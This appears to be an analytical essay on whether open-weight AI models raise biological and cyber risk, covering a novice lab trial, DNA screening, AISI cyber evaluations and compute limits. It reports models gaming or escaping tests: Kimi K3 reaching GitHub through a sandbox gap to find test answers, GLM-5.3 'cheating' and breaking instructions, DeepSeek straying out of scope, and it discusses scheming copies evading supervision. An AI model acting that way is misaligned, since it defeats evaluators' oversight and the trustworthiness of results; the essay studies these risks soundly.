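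The budget is the most plausible part of Helm-Burger's claim. In 2002, microbiologists spent $300,000 to build a virus's genome from scratch, and the same material now costs less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper that staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the American think tank IFP. The death toll is much more speculative. Covid-19 killed millions, so an attack that killed billions would have to be at least a hundred times deadlier, and nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon. Greenblatt's two conditions are easier to check.

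### How much computing power it would take

An AI that only gives advice costs little to run. In the laboratory trial described below, the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost about $14 at Moonshot's price for output from Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month of continuous output from one copy would cost about $3,000, well within Helm-Burger's budget.

Designing a new pathogen might take more computation, but computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, describes an open-source protein-design tool, released in December 2025, that runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. The experts NTI consulted still saw refinement rather than a fundamental shift, and AI models trained on biological data continued to do poorly on problems unlike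 those in their training. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* likewise identifies poor data and the complexity of living things as the significant constraints.

Greenblatt's first condition is therefore probably already met. A shortage of computing power may limit other kinds of harm, but it offers little protection against biological weapons, so most of the argument depends on skilled labour.

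### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on skill comes from an experiment in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally screen requests, were off, so in that respect the models resembled open-weight models.

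From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

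Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. On one core task, keeping cells alive in culture, 68.8 per cent of the language-model group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, of whom 55.3 per cent succeeded. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the language-model group had the higher completion rate on 21. They then pooled the evidence in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few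 people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the language models had doubled the odds of completion, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. The results are compatible with an increase in the completion rate from 6.6 to about 17 per cent.

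Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants were novices who often couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Trained researchers can ask better questions and notice mistakes, so they may gain more from the same model. But the trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants worked in an already equipped laboratory and never had to obtain restricted materials or combine the steps into one project.

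Staff at Sentinel Bio, which helped to fund the trial, write in the IFP paper that they would bet on this being the last null result of its kind. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated the effect of language models, expecting them to raise completion of the core sequence from 12 to 27 per cent.

### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons of these kinds, which take rare expertise to make. MCNAIR's independent *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes a model at CB-2 as one that lets a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised experts it would otherwise need.

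Anthropic (2026) treats both Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model released in October, as CB-1 models. It judges that Opus does not reach CB-2. These decisions are partly precautionary, and for Haiku the company relied on automated tests alone. But if Haiku's classification is right, this level of ability no longer requires a company's largest model.

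Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 report on that model and Mythos 5, calls the judgement about new weapons "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This finding is the relevant one for open weights because an attacker can run a published model without safeguards. If open models trail closed ones in biology by the general lag of four to six months, an open model with similar abilities would appear between October and December 2026.

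Other developers and testers also report rapid progress. xAI found a "material improvement" in the biological abilities of Grok 4.6. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they outscored every human expert on its knowledge tests. These versions also did well on longer practical tasks, but those results were less conclusive. The laboratory trial is a reason for caution about such scores, because the 2025 models also did very well on written tests but helped novices only a little.

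Much less is known about open models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared how often 52 open and closed models refused dangerous questions about biology. Refusal rates ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate. These rates show whether a model will answer more than how capable it is, and fine-tuning can remove refusals. Apart from OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss in 2025, developers have published little about what their open models can do in biology after hostile fine-tuning.

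Developers of closed models can also adjust safeguards to the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model was trained to refuse more kinds of requests from users whom the company has flagged as high-risk. This safeguard does not work for private copies of an open-weight model, because nobody can flag their users.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that if developers publish models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, the expected toll would be around 100,000 more deaths a year than if all such models were closed and well protected. The expected toll could be this high even if an attack in any given year remained unlikely. It could mean a 1 per cent chance each year of ten million deaths, or a one in 10,000 chance of a billion. The essay compares this toll with the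 benefits of open models to safety research, which could outweigh it by reducing the danger from later and much stronger AIs. The estimate is a judgement, and no experiment supports it directly.

### Is physical work still the bottleneck?

Sceptics reply that learning how to make a biological weapon is easier than developing one. The 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science* cites a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who argued that development is by far the greater obstacle. If so, an open language model adds only marginally to the danger, and the risk of biological weapons is a poor reason to restrict it.

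The trial gives this view some support. More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core sequence, even with a laboratory, free materials and eight weeks of paid time. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text could not. Participants who used the language models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

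Other details suggest that lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than the low completion rate implies. Growing cells was supposed to be hard without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. On one of the tasks that most people failed, the language models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. Those were errors of knowledge and reasoning, and a better model would make fewer of them. That rate therefore reflects bad advice as well as poor manual skill.

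Greenblatt's argument also concerns a much stronger AI than any in the trial, one that could presumably plan a project, interpret a failed experiment and explain the next step to a beginner. Someone would still have to do the physical work, but perhaps not an expert, and his second condition requires only that very skilled labour be unnecessary. Such an AI could not make cells grow faster or produce equipment its operator doesn't have, so it would probably shorten a project mainly by reducing the number of failed attempts.

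Repeating the trial with the models of late 2026, and with trained biologists as well as novices, would help show how much of the difficulty lies in judgement and how much in practice. No such trial appears to have been published. Until one is, it seems reasonable to treat the second condition as unmet for novices using 2025 models, uncertain for skilled people using current models, and likely to be met at some point on the way to transformative AI.

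### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Defences that work outside the model protect people no matter which AI an attacker uses. But they take years to build, far longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones.

The most developed safety option that remains after release is screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which companies make for laboratories around the world. A company that screens compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Screening would stop people who cannot get the material any other way, and it can alert the police to someone's intentions before any harm occurs. It would do little against a government that makes its own material or someone who already has a dangerous pathogen.

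Most screening of synthetic DNA orders is still voluntary. Gammack, an executive at a synthetic DNA company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that firms that screen orders bear the cost and may lose business to firms that don't. The problem he describes is real, though his company would benefit from rules that bind its competitors. Support for such rules is unusually broad. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

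On 5 November 2026 the White House issued screening rules for synthetic DNA that cover only people who receive federal money for life sciences research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that they will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, whereas the previous rules let suppliers vouch for their own. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

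The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. Drew Endy of Stanford University questions whether NIST will get the money to carry out its role, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only within the United States (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

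Most companies that make gene-length DNA are outside the United States. IFP counts roughly 200 worldwide, with 33 per cent in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore recommends putting screening on the agenda of AI talks between the two governments. American rules may have some effect abroad even without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, and IFP reports that a German company improved its screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

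Gammack and ChinaTalk both suggest that a single careless supplier can defeat the whole system. IFP disagrees, on the grounds that an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks exposure with every order. A simplified version of its model shows what this depends on. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and q the chance that a caught attacker is arrested or gives up. If the attacker chooses suppliers at random and otherwise keeps trying, a single order succeeds with probability s = 1 − ce, and the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

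s / (s + (1 − s)q)

The table sets e at 90 per cent, in line with IFP's target.

| Suppliers that screen | Attacker succeeds if half of those caught stop | Attacker succeeds if all of those caught stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 91% |
| 20% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% | 44% | 28% |
| 100% | 18% | 10% |

If getting caught had no consequences, q would be zero and a persistent attacker would eventually succeed, whatever the coverage. Reporting and record-keeping therefore matter as much as refusing orders. The table leaves out people whom screening deters from trying, though IFP considers deterrence one of screening's main benefits. But even at IFP's goal of 80 per cent coverage by 2030, screening reduces the risk from a determined attacker but does not come close to eliminating it.

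Progress on nucleic acid screening has been slow and reversible. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first voluntary American guidance to 2010. A later order tied screening to federal funding, and another reversed it in 2025. Cost explains little of the delay. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18.

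Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that recent technological advances have also made current screening methods insufficient on their own. They are working on better methods, but accept that screening may turn out less robust than they had hoped. This admission is more credible because they were writing for Sentinel Bio, one of the main funders of screening, which has an incentive to defend it.

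### Access to laboratories and equipment

Greenblatt's example of an outside defence was restricting access to laboratories. This would stop an attacker who has a capable AI but no laboratory. It could also block a route that stronger AIs might open, since a person without laboratory skills could in principle hire one of the companies that run experiments for customers or one of the laboratories that are largely automated.

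Restricting ordinary equipment would achieve little, because too many people use it for harmless work and substitutes are easy to find. Sentinel Bio and its partners compared more than 200 possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. They identified collections of live pathogens, contract laboratories and automated laboratories as the next places to secure.

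That work has barely begun, as Monrad and colleagues announced a programme for it only in November 2026, and its priorities are still provisional. The new American policy does require laboratory machines that make DNA to refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not approved. According to Gronvall, however, this applies only to new machines, and the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but does not require it. IFP knew of nobody who worked full-time on securing such machines.

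Governments have more experience supervising research itself. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets out rules the White House approved in July to replace the 2024 rules. Such rules mainly reach institutions that already answer to a regulator or funder. They could prevent a dangerous accident or expose a malicious employee, but they offer little protection against someone working in secret.

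### Detection, vaccines and protective equipment

If an attack gets past these barriers, the outcome depends on how quickly people notice and how well they can protect themselves. Early detection gives people time to respond while an outbreak is small, although it prevents nothing by itself. If cases double every four days, a warning twelve days sooner lets the response begin with an eighth as many cases.

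Many countries expanded sewage testing for disease during the covid-19 pandemic, so a basic system can be built within a year or two. But most of these programmes test for a fixed list of diseases, which would not include a new pathogen. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could detect one, but building a network that does this routinely in most of the world would probably take many more years.

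Vaccines protect people against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, and IFP regards vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment as the long-term solution. It expects developing and deploying them to take years even if AI speeds up the research. Although the covid-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. IFP expects that the response to an attack in the near future would closely resemble the one in 2020, with lockdowns until vaccines arrived.

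*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) calls for at least as much attention to how AI can improve biological defence as to how AI threatens it. A transformatively powerful AI should help to design vaccines, but scientists can already design one within days of an outbreak. The slow steps are trials, approval, manufacture and persuading people to accept the vaccine. The physical bottleneck that sceptics expect to slow attackers therefore slows defenders too, and more severely, because an attacker needs to complete one project while defenders have to reach billions of people.

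Protective equipment avoids some of these delays. A good mask filters the air whatever pathogen is in it, so governments can stockpile masks before they know what the threat will be. Gronvall, who considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many, wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. Those investments would still help if screening failed or if the next pandemic had nothing to do with AI.

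## Cyberattacks

An AI can plan and carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, so attackers avoid the laboratory work that slows down biological weapons. Greenblatt was still hopeful, suggesting that the worst AI-enabled cyberattacks may depend heavily on scale, in which case a shortage of computing power would limit them, and that AI may not favour attackers overall in cybersecurity. Testers have now measured how well open models attack simulated networks, and spies have used open models against real ones.

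### When scale matters

The cost of attacking many targets has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of targets. If F is the cost of preparing the attack, for instance by finding a flaw, and c is the additional cost of each target, then attacking N targets costs

F + N × c

Scale matters when c is large. Organisations build their networks differently, so an intruder usually has to explore each one, work out what is valuable and get past its protection. Doing this to a thousand companies takes roughly a thousand times the work. Long campaigns also take a lot of work, since the intruder has to stay hidden for months and react whenever the defenders change something. An attacker with one copy of an AI could then harm only a few organisations at a time, and the rest would have some warning.

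When c is close to zero, one successful attack can reach everyone who shares a piece of software or a supplier. In 2017 Russian military hackers planted the NotPetya malware in the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself to companies around the world, which lost billions of dollars. In December 2025 developers disclosed a serious flaw in React, which many websites use, and released patches at the same time. Working attack code appeared the next day, according to the technology site SiliconANGLE, and within four days the security company CrowdStrike was tracking signs of intrusion at more than 80 victims. CrowdStrike (2026) also reports that attackers linked to North Korea tampered with 131 trusted software packages that people use to build AI systems.

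A limit on computing power would do little against attacks like these, because attackers use most of it to succeed the first time. However, when targets share the same software, defenders can fix the flaw in one place.

None of these attacks came close to the harm in Greenblatt's estimates. To kill very large numbers of people, a cyberattack would probably have to disable power, water or hospitals in many places for a long time. The best argument that the worst attacks need scale is that operators of such systems use varied equipment and can often restore service by hand. This argument fails if many of the systems depend on the same vulnerable component.

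### How far behind open models were in July

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber ability. Researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which test single skills such as finding a flaw in a program. The 18 easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the eight hardest normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience in security.

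The researchers also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model generally made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The table shows which closed models the two open ones resembled.

| Open model | On the 70 narrow tasks | On the 32-step network | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
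|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a seven-month-old closed model that was itself behind the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The results also don't show whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

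The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's counterpart to AISI, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but well below the strongest closed American models. It is less certain that the gap is steadily closing. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated in April that open models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. These estimates use different tests, and together they are consistent with either a stable lag of about half a year or a shrinking one.

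The difference in cost is more striking than the lag. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 for the open models in the table. A cheap run may achieve little, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and costs will differ for anyone who rents or owns the hardware. But they suggest that open models have made c, the cost of each additional target, very small for the simpler parts of an attack.

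Real attackers would find many networks harder than The Last Ones. It had no staff or software defending it, and a model could set off alarms without consequences. The designers had also built in a route to completing the attack. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI also warned against using the current lag to predict future ones. GLM-5.2 had matched only closed models released no later than February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and the July results do not show whether open models will make similar jumps.

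### Whether open models kept to that timetable

AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. If open models followed after the same four to seven months, one would complete it between August and November.

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, did so slightly early. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in and told it to attack.

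Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models. It completed the network in one of ten attempts, while two of the closed models did so in six and seven of ten. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable model. If the true rate is one in ten, seven independent attempts give about a 52 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52). Active defenders would weaken this advantage, because a failed attempt may alert them.

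On harder tasks, Kimi K3 had not caught up with April's closed models. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* gives scores of 32 per cent for Kimi K3, 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, on about half of the flaws, but Kimi K3 never did.

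The security company Irregular also found both progress and unreliability. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 is the first open model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. On real software, the model made some progress but had no verified success.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August, may have gone further. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare its ability to build complete attacks on software with that of Mythos Preview. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has an interest in showing that open releases are dangerous. Epoch AI's index appears to place GLM-5.3 lower, since a lag of six to seven months would put an August release level with the closed models of January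 or February, before Mythos Preview. Both assessments could be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building attacks and weaker at other cyber tasks.

Meanwhile, closed models can now break into better-defended simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to get through it. With their cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

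That network had automated protection on its machines but still no people or AI systems responding to alarms. A mistake in its set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI can break into any well-run company. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and if open models again followed four to seven months later, one would achieve the same result between January and April 2027. AISI warns about this kind of projection, which also assumes that someone publishes such a model. Moonshot and Tencent have already reduced the cyber ability of their newest open releases.

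### Kimi K3's reported escape

In early August, news outlets said Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) compared the event to breaches by American companies' models. In November, Ding and Anderson still attributed the environment to AISI.

The test was in fact run by an American start-up, Frontier Security, using Inspect, a free testing tool that AISI publishes. Ticong (2026) explains in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that Frontier Security expected its set-up to block outside access, but the network settings allowed connections to the code-sharing site GitHub. Kimi K3 discovered this, downloaded the test's public files and searched them for the answers. It did not attack anybody. AISI called the claims about its tool "inaccurate and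 irresponsible" and pointed out that users are responsible for configuring it.

So Kimi K3 used access that someone had mistakenly left open. This showed much less hacking skill than the headlines suggested, and it is no evidence of a hidden long-term aim. It is still relevant to careless operators, who will make similar mistakes with their own networks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, another open model, also violated its instructions in some of Irregular's tests.

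### Attacks with a DeepSeek model

In October 2026, CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, an espionage group it links to China, had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

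The number of attacks that succeeded is less clear. CrowdStrike's written report confirms that the intruders were active inside nine organisations. The company later told the news site CyberScoop that the intruders had compromised about 140, and The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) repeats this figure. However, the total includes cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it is safer to rely on the nine confirmed cases.

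The campaign shows how much AI has already reduced the labour needed for large-scale intrusions. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person working by hand typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, whereas the agents could exceed 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike expects such tools to let "small teams" quickly extend intrusions to many targets at once.

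Computing power was probably a minor expense. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the price AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4-Pro, that would cost about $17, and 200 such intrusions would cost about $3,300. At the price for Opus 4.6, the 200 intrusions would cost about $240,000. The group may have used a different DeepSeek version at another price, but a state could afford even $240,000. Limits on computing power could prevent the worst cyberattacks only if those attacks needed vastly more computation than this.

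Human attention was the scarcer resource, since an operator chose the targets and gave the agents instructions at important points. Google researchers have seen no evidence of hacking without a person in charge, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. A transformatively powerful AI could presumably choose targets and direct the agents itself, so human attention might no longer limit attackers.

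It is harder to tell how much the release of DeepSeek's weights contributed. If the group used a hosted service, the host could have noticed and stopped it. The software that directed the agents also works with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its author withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate, as copies of an open-weight model would if its developer withdrew it.

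Researchers at the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 think openness attracts attackers. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, they report that state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after giving routine work to AI. These groups like DeepSeek's models because they are cheap and easy to customise and have weak safeguards. TeamT5 had recorded no attack with Kimi K3 by August and believed the model cost too much to run. The researchers also found a group using Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company, so keeping a model closed does not fully prevent attackers from using it. The marginal risk of an open release is that it allows cheaper and less visible attacks.

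### Open models in cyber defence

Defenders have used open models for work that closed ones refused to do. Hugging Face did this with GLM-5.2 and other open models when it investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, which ran on closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The episode is good evidence that defenders need some model that will handle hostile code. That model may not have to be open, since OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give verified defenders access to less restricted models. But verification takes time, which a company in the middle of an attack may not have, and small organisations may never qualify.

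The low cost of open models helps defenders too. A Security, an Israeli company, tested how well models found flaws it had planted in web applications with realistic defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them per run, at $0.81 for each confirmed flaw. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The closed models cost $9.54 to $31.85 per flaw. The test did not include Anthropic's models, and the costs covered only part of a full search.

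DeepSeek also went outside the part of the system it was supposed to examine more often than the other models did. This would matter little to an attacker, but a defender could end up testing or damaging someone else's system. Defenders therefore have to spend effort controlling the model, while attackers can let it run.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both can be right, because defenders can share a fix with almost no effort, but each hospital still has to install it.

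### Faster patches and slow updates

Defenders' best opportunity is the time they have to prepare before open models catch up. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected organisations early access, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mediafax reports on a paper comparing 13 large American firms in the programme with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. The American firms disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected from the comparison. The increase was only about 40 per cent when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic also chose the participants, which could bias the results, and the disclosed flaws have not necessarily been repaired.

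A developer of open models can also do some of this work. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published GLM-5.3's weights. This requires little of the developer and leaves the released model fully useful to defenders, but it helps only with the flaws the developer finds.

How much a warning helps depends on how quickly people install the patch. Suppose a million computers run a program with a serious flaw. A tenth of them never receive updates, and among the others, half of those still vulnerable install the patch every 30 days. Two days after the patch comes out, about 960,000 computers are still exposed. After five months, about 128,000 are.

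The first figure matters because attackers act quickly. In the first half of 2026, they began using publicly available attack code within 48 hours in 88 per cent of the cases CrowdStrike observed. If defenders find the flaw with a closed model and release the patch five months before an equally capable open model appears, attackers using the open model have far fewer targets. Another five months would reduce the number of targets only to about 101,000, because nearly all the remaining computers never update. A longer delay before publication mainly helps organisations that use the extra time.

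These invented figures make defence look easier than it is in one respect, since attackers can learn from a patch that a flaw exists and then have a reason to look for it. But they suggest why the balance between attack and defence can differ so much between targets. Browsers and phones update automatically, and their developers can afford to search for flaws with the best models available. If they keep doing so, AI could plausibly make these products safer than before. Many factories, hospitals and water companies cannot update so easily, so a published model may give attackers an advantage there for years.

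Greenblatt's doubt about an overall advantage for attackers is therefore reasonable for well-maintained software, but much less reassuring for infrastructure, where successful attacks have the worst consequences. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's latest results by telling organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Disconnecting an old system is inconvenient and sometimes impossible, but it doesn't require defenders to find the flaw before attackers do.

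## Limits on computing power as limits on the number of bad actions

Greenblatt hoped that scarce computing power would limit the total number of bad actions and keep rogue people or rogue AIs from quickly starting an intelligence explosion. But a shortage would not stop someone from getting advice about a pathogen, and computing power was probably a minor expense in Vapor Panda's attacks on more than 200 organisations.

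Limits on computing power can still restrict the number of bad actions after a release, because publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone hardware. This works only if compute is concentrated and whoever holds it is careful.

### An illustration with ten million copies

Suppose the world's hardware could run 10 million copies of a transformatively powerful model at once. If careful operators hold 95 per cent of that hardware, 500,000 copies are uncontrolled, and if they hold 99.9 per cent, the number falls to 10,000. The last column of the table is based on the further assumption that one uncontrolled copy in 10,000 has a malicious operator. All these inputs are invented.

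| Share in careful hands | Uncontrolled copies | Careful copies per uncontrolled copy | Copies with a malicious operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500,000 | 19 | 50 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 99 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 999 | 1 |
| 99.9999% | 10 | about a million | 0.001 |

When computing power is concentrated among careful operators, it is much easier for their AI copies to outnumber the uncontrolled ones than it is to keep the number of uncontrolled copies small. If careful operators hold 95 per cent of computing power, their copies outnumber the rest by 19 to 1, but reducing the uncontrolled copies to ten would take more concentration than any industry has.

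If the model obeys its operators, the last column is the relevant one, and Greenblatt's "small to moderate" describes it fairly well. If the model is scheming, every uncontrolled copy could take bad actions, and half a million copies is more than a moderate number.

The ceiling also rises every year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, 10 million copies would become 46 million after one year and about 212 million after two. To keep the uncontrolled number at 500,000, the careful share would have to rise from 95 per cent to 98.9 per cent after one year and 99.8 per cent after two.

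### Harms that depend on the ratio

The ratio matters most where the two sides compete. A rogue group that wants to build the strongest AI, or to gain money and influence, has to outdo everyone else trying to do the same. In cybersecurity, the ratio helps defenders when each target takes separate work, because with 19 times as many copies they can search their own systems far more thoroughly than attackers can.

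Some harms require only one successful attempt, such as releasing a contagious pathogen or exploiting a flaw in software that many hospitals share. For these harms, 10,000 remaining uncontrolled copies are almost as dangerous as 500,000, and the offence-defence balance decides the outcome.

Even a good ratio helps only if people use their copies for defence, and most careful operators will have bought their hardware for other purposes. Suppose 1 per cent of the 9.5 million copies run by careful operators work on defence. These 95,000 copies would outnumber the 50 run by malicious operators by 1,900 to 1. If the model is scheming, however, they would face up to 500,000 copies, more than five for each defender, and the defenders would be copies of the same scheming model, working more slowly under supervision. The compute argument is therefore much stronger against human malice than against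 scheming, although Greenblatt offered it for both.

### Who holds the hardware

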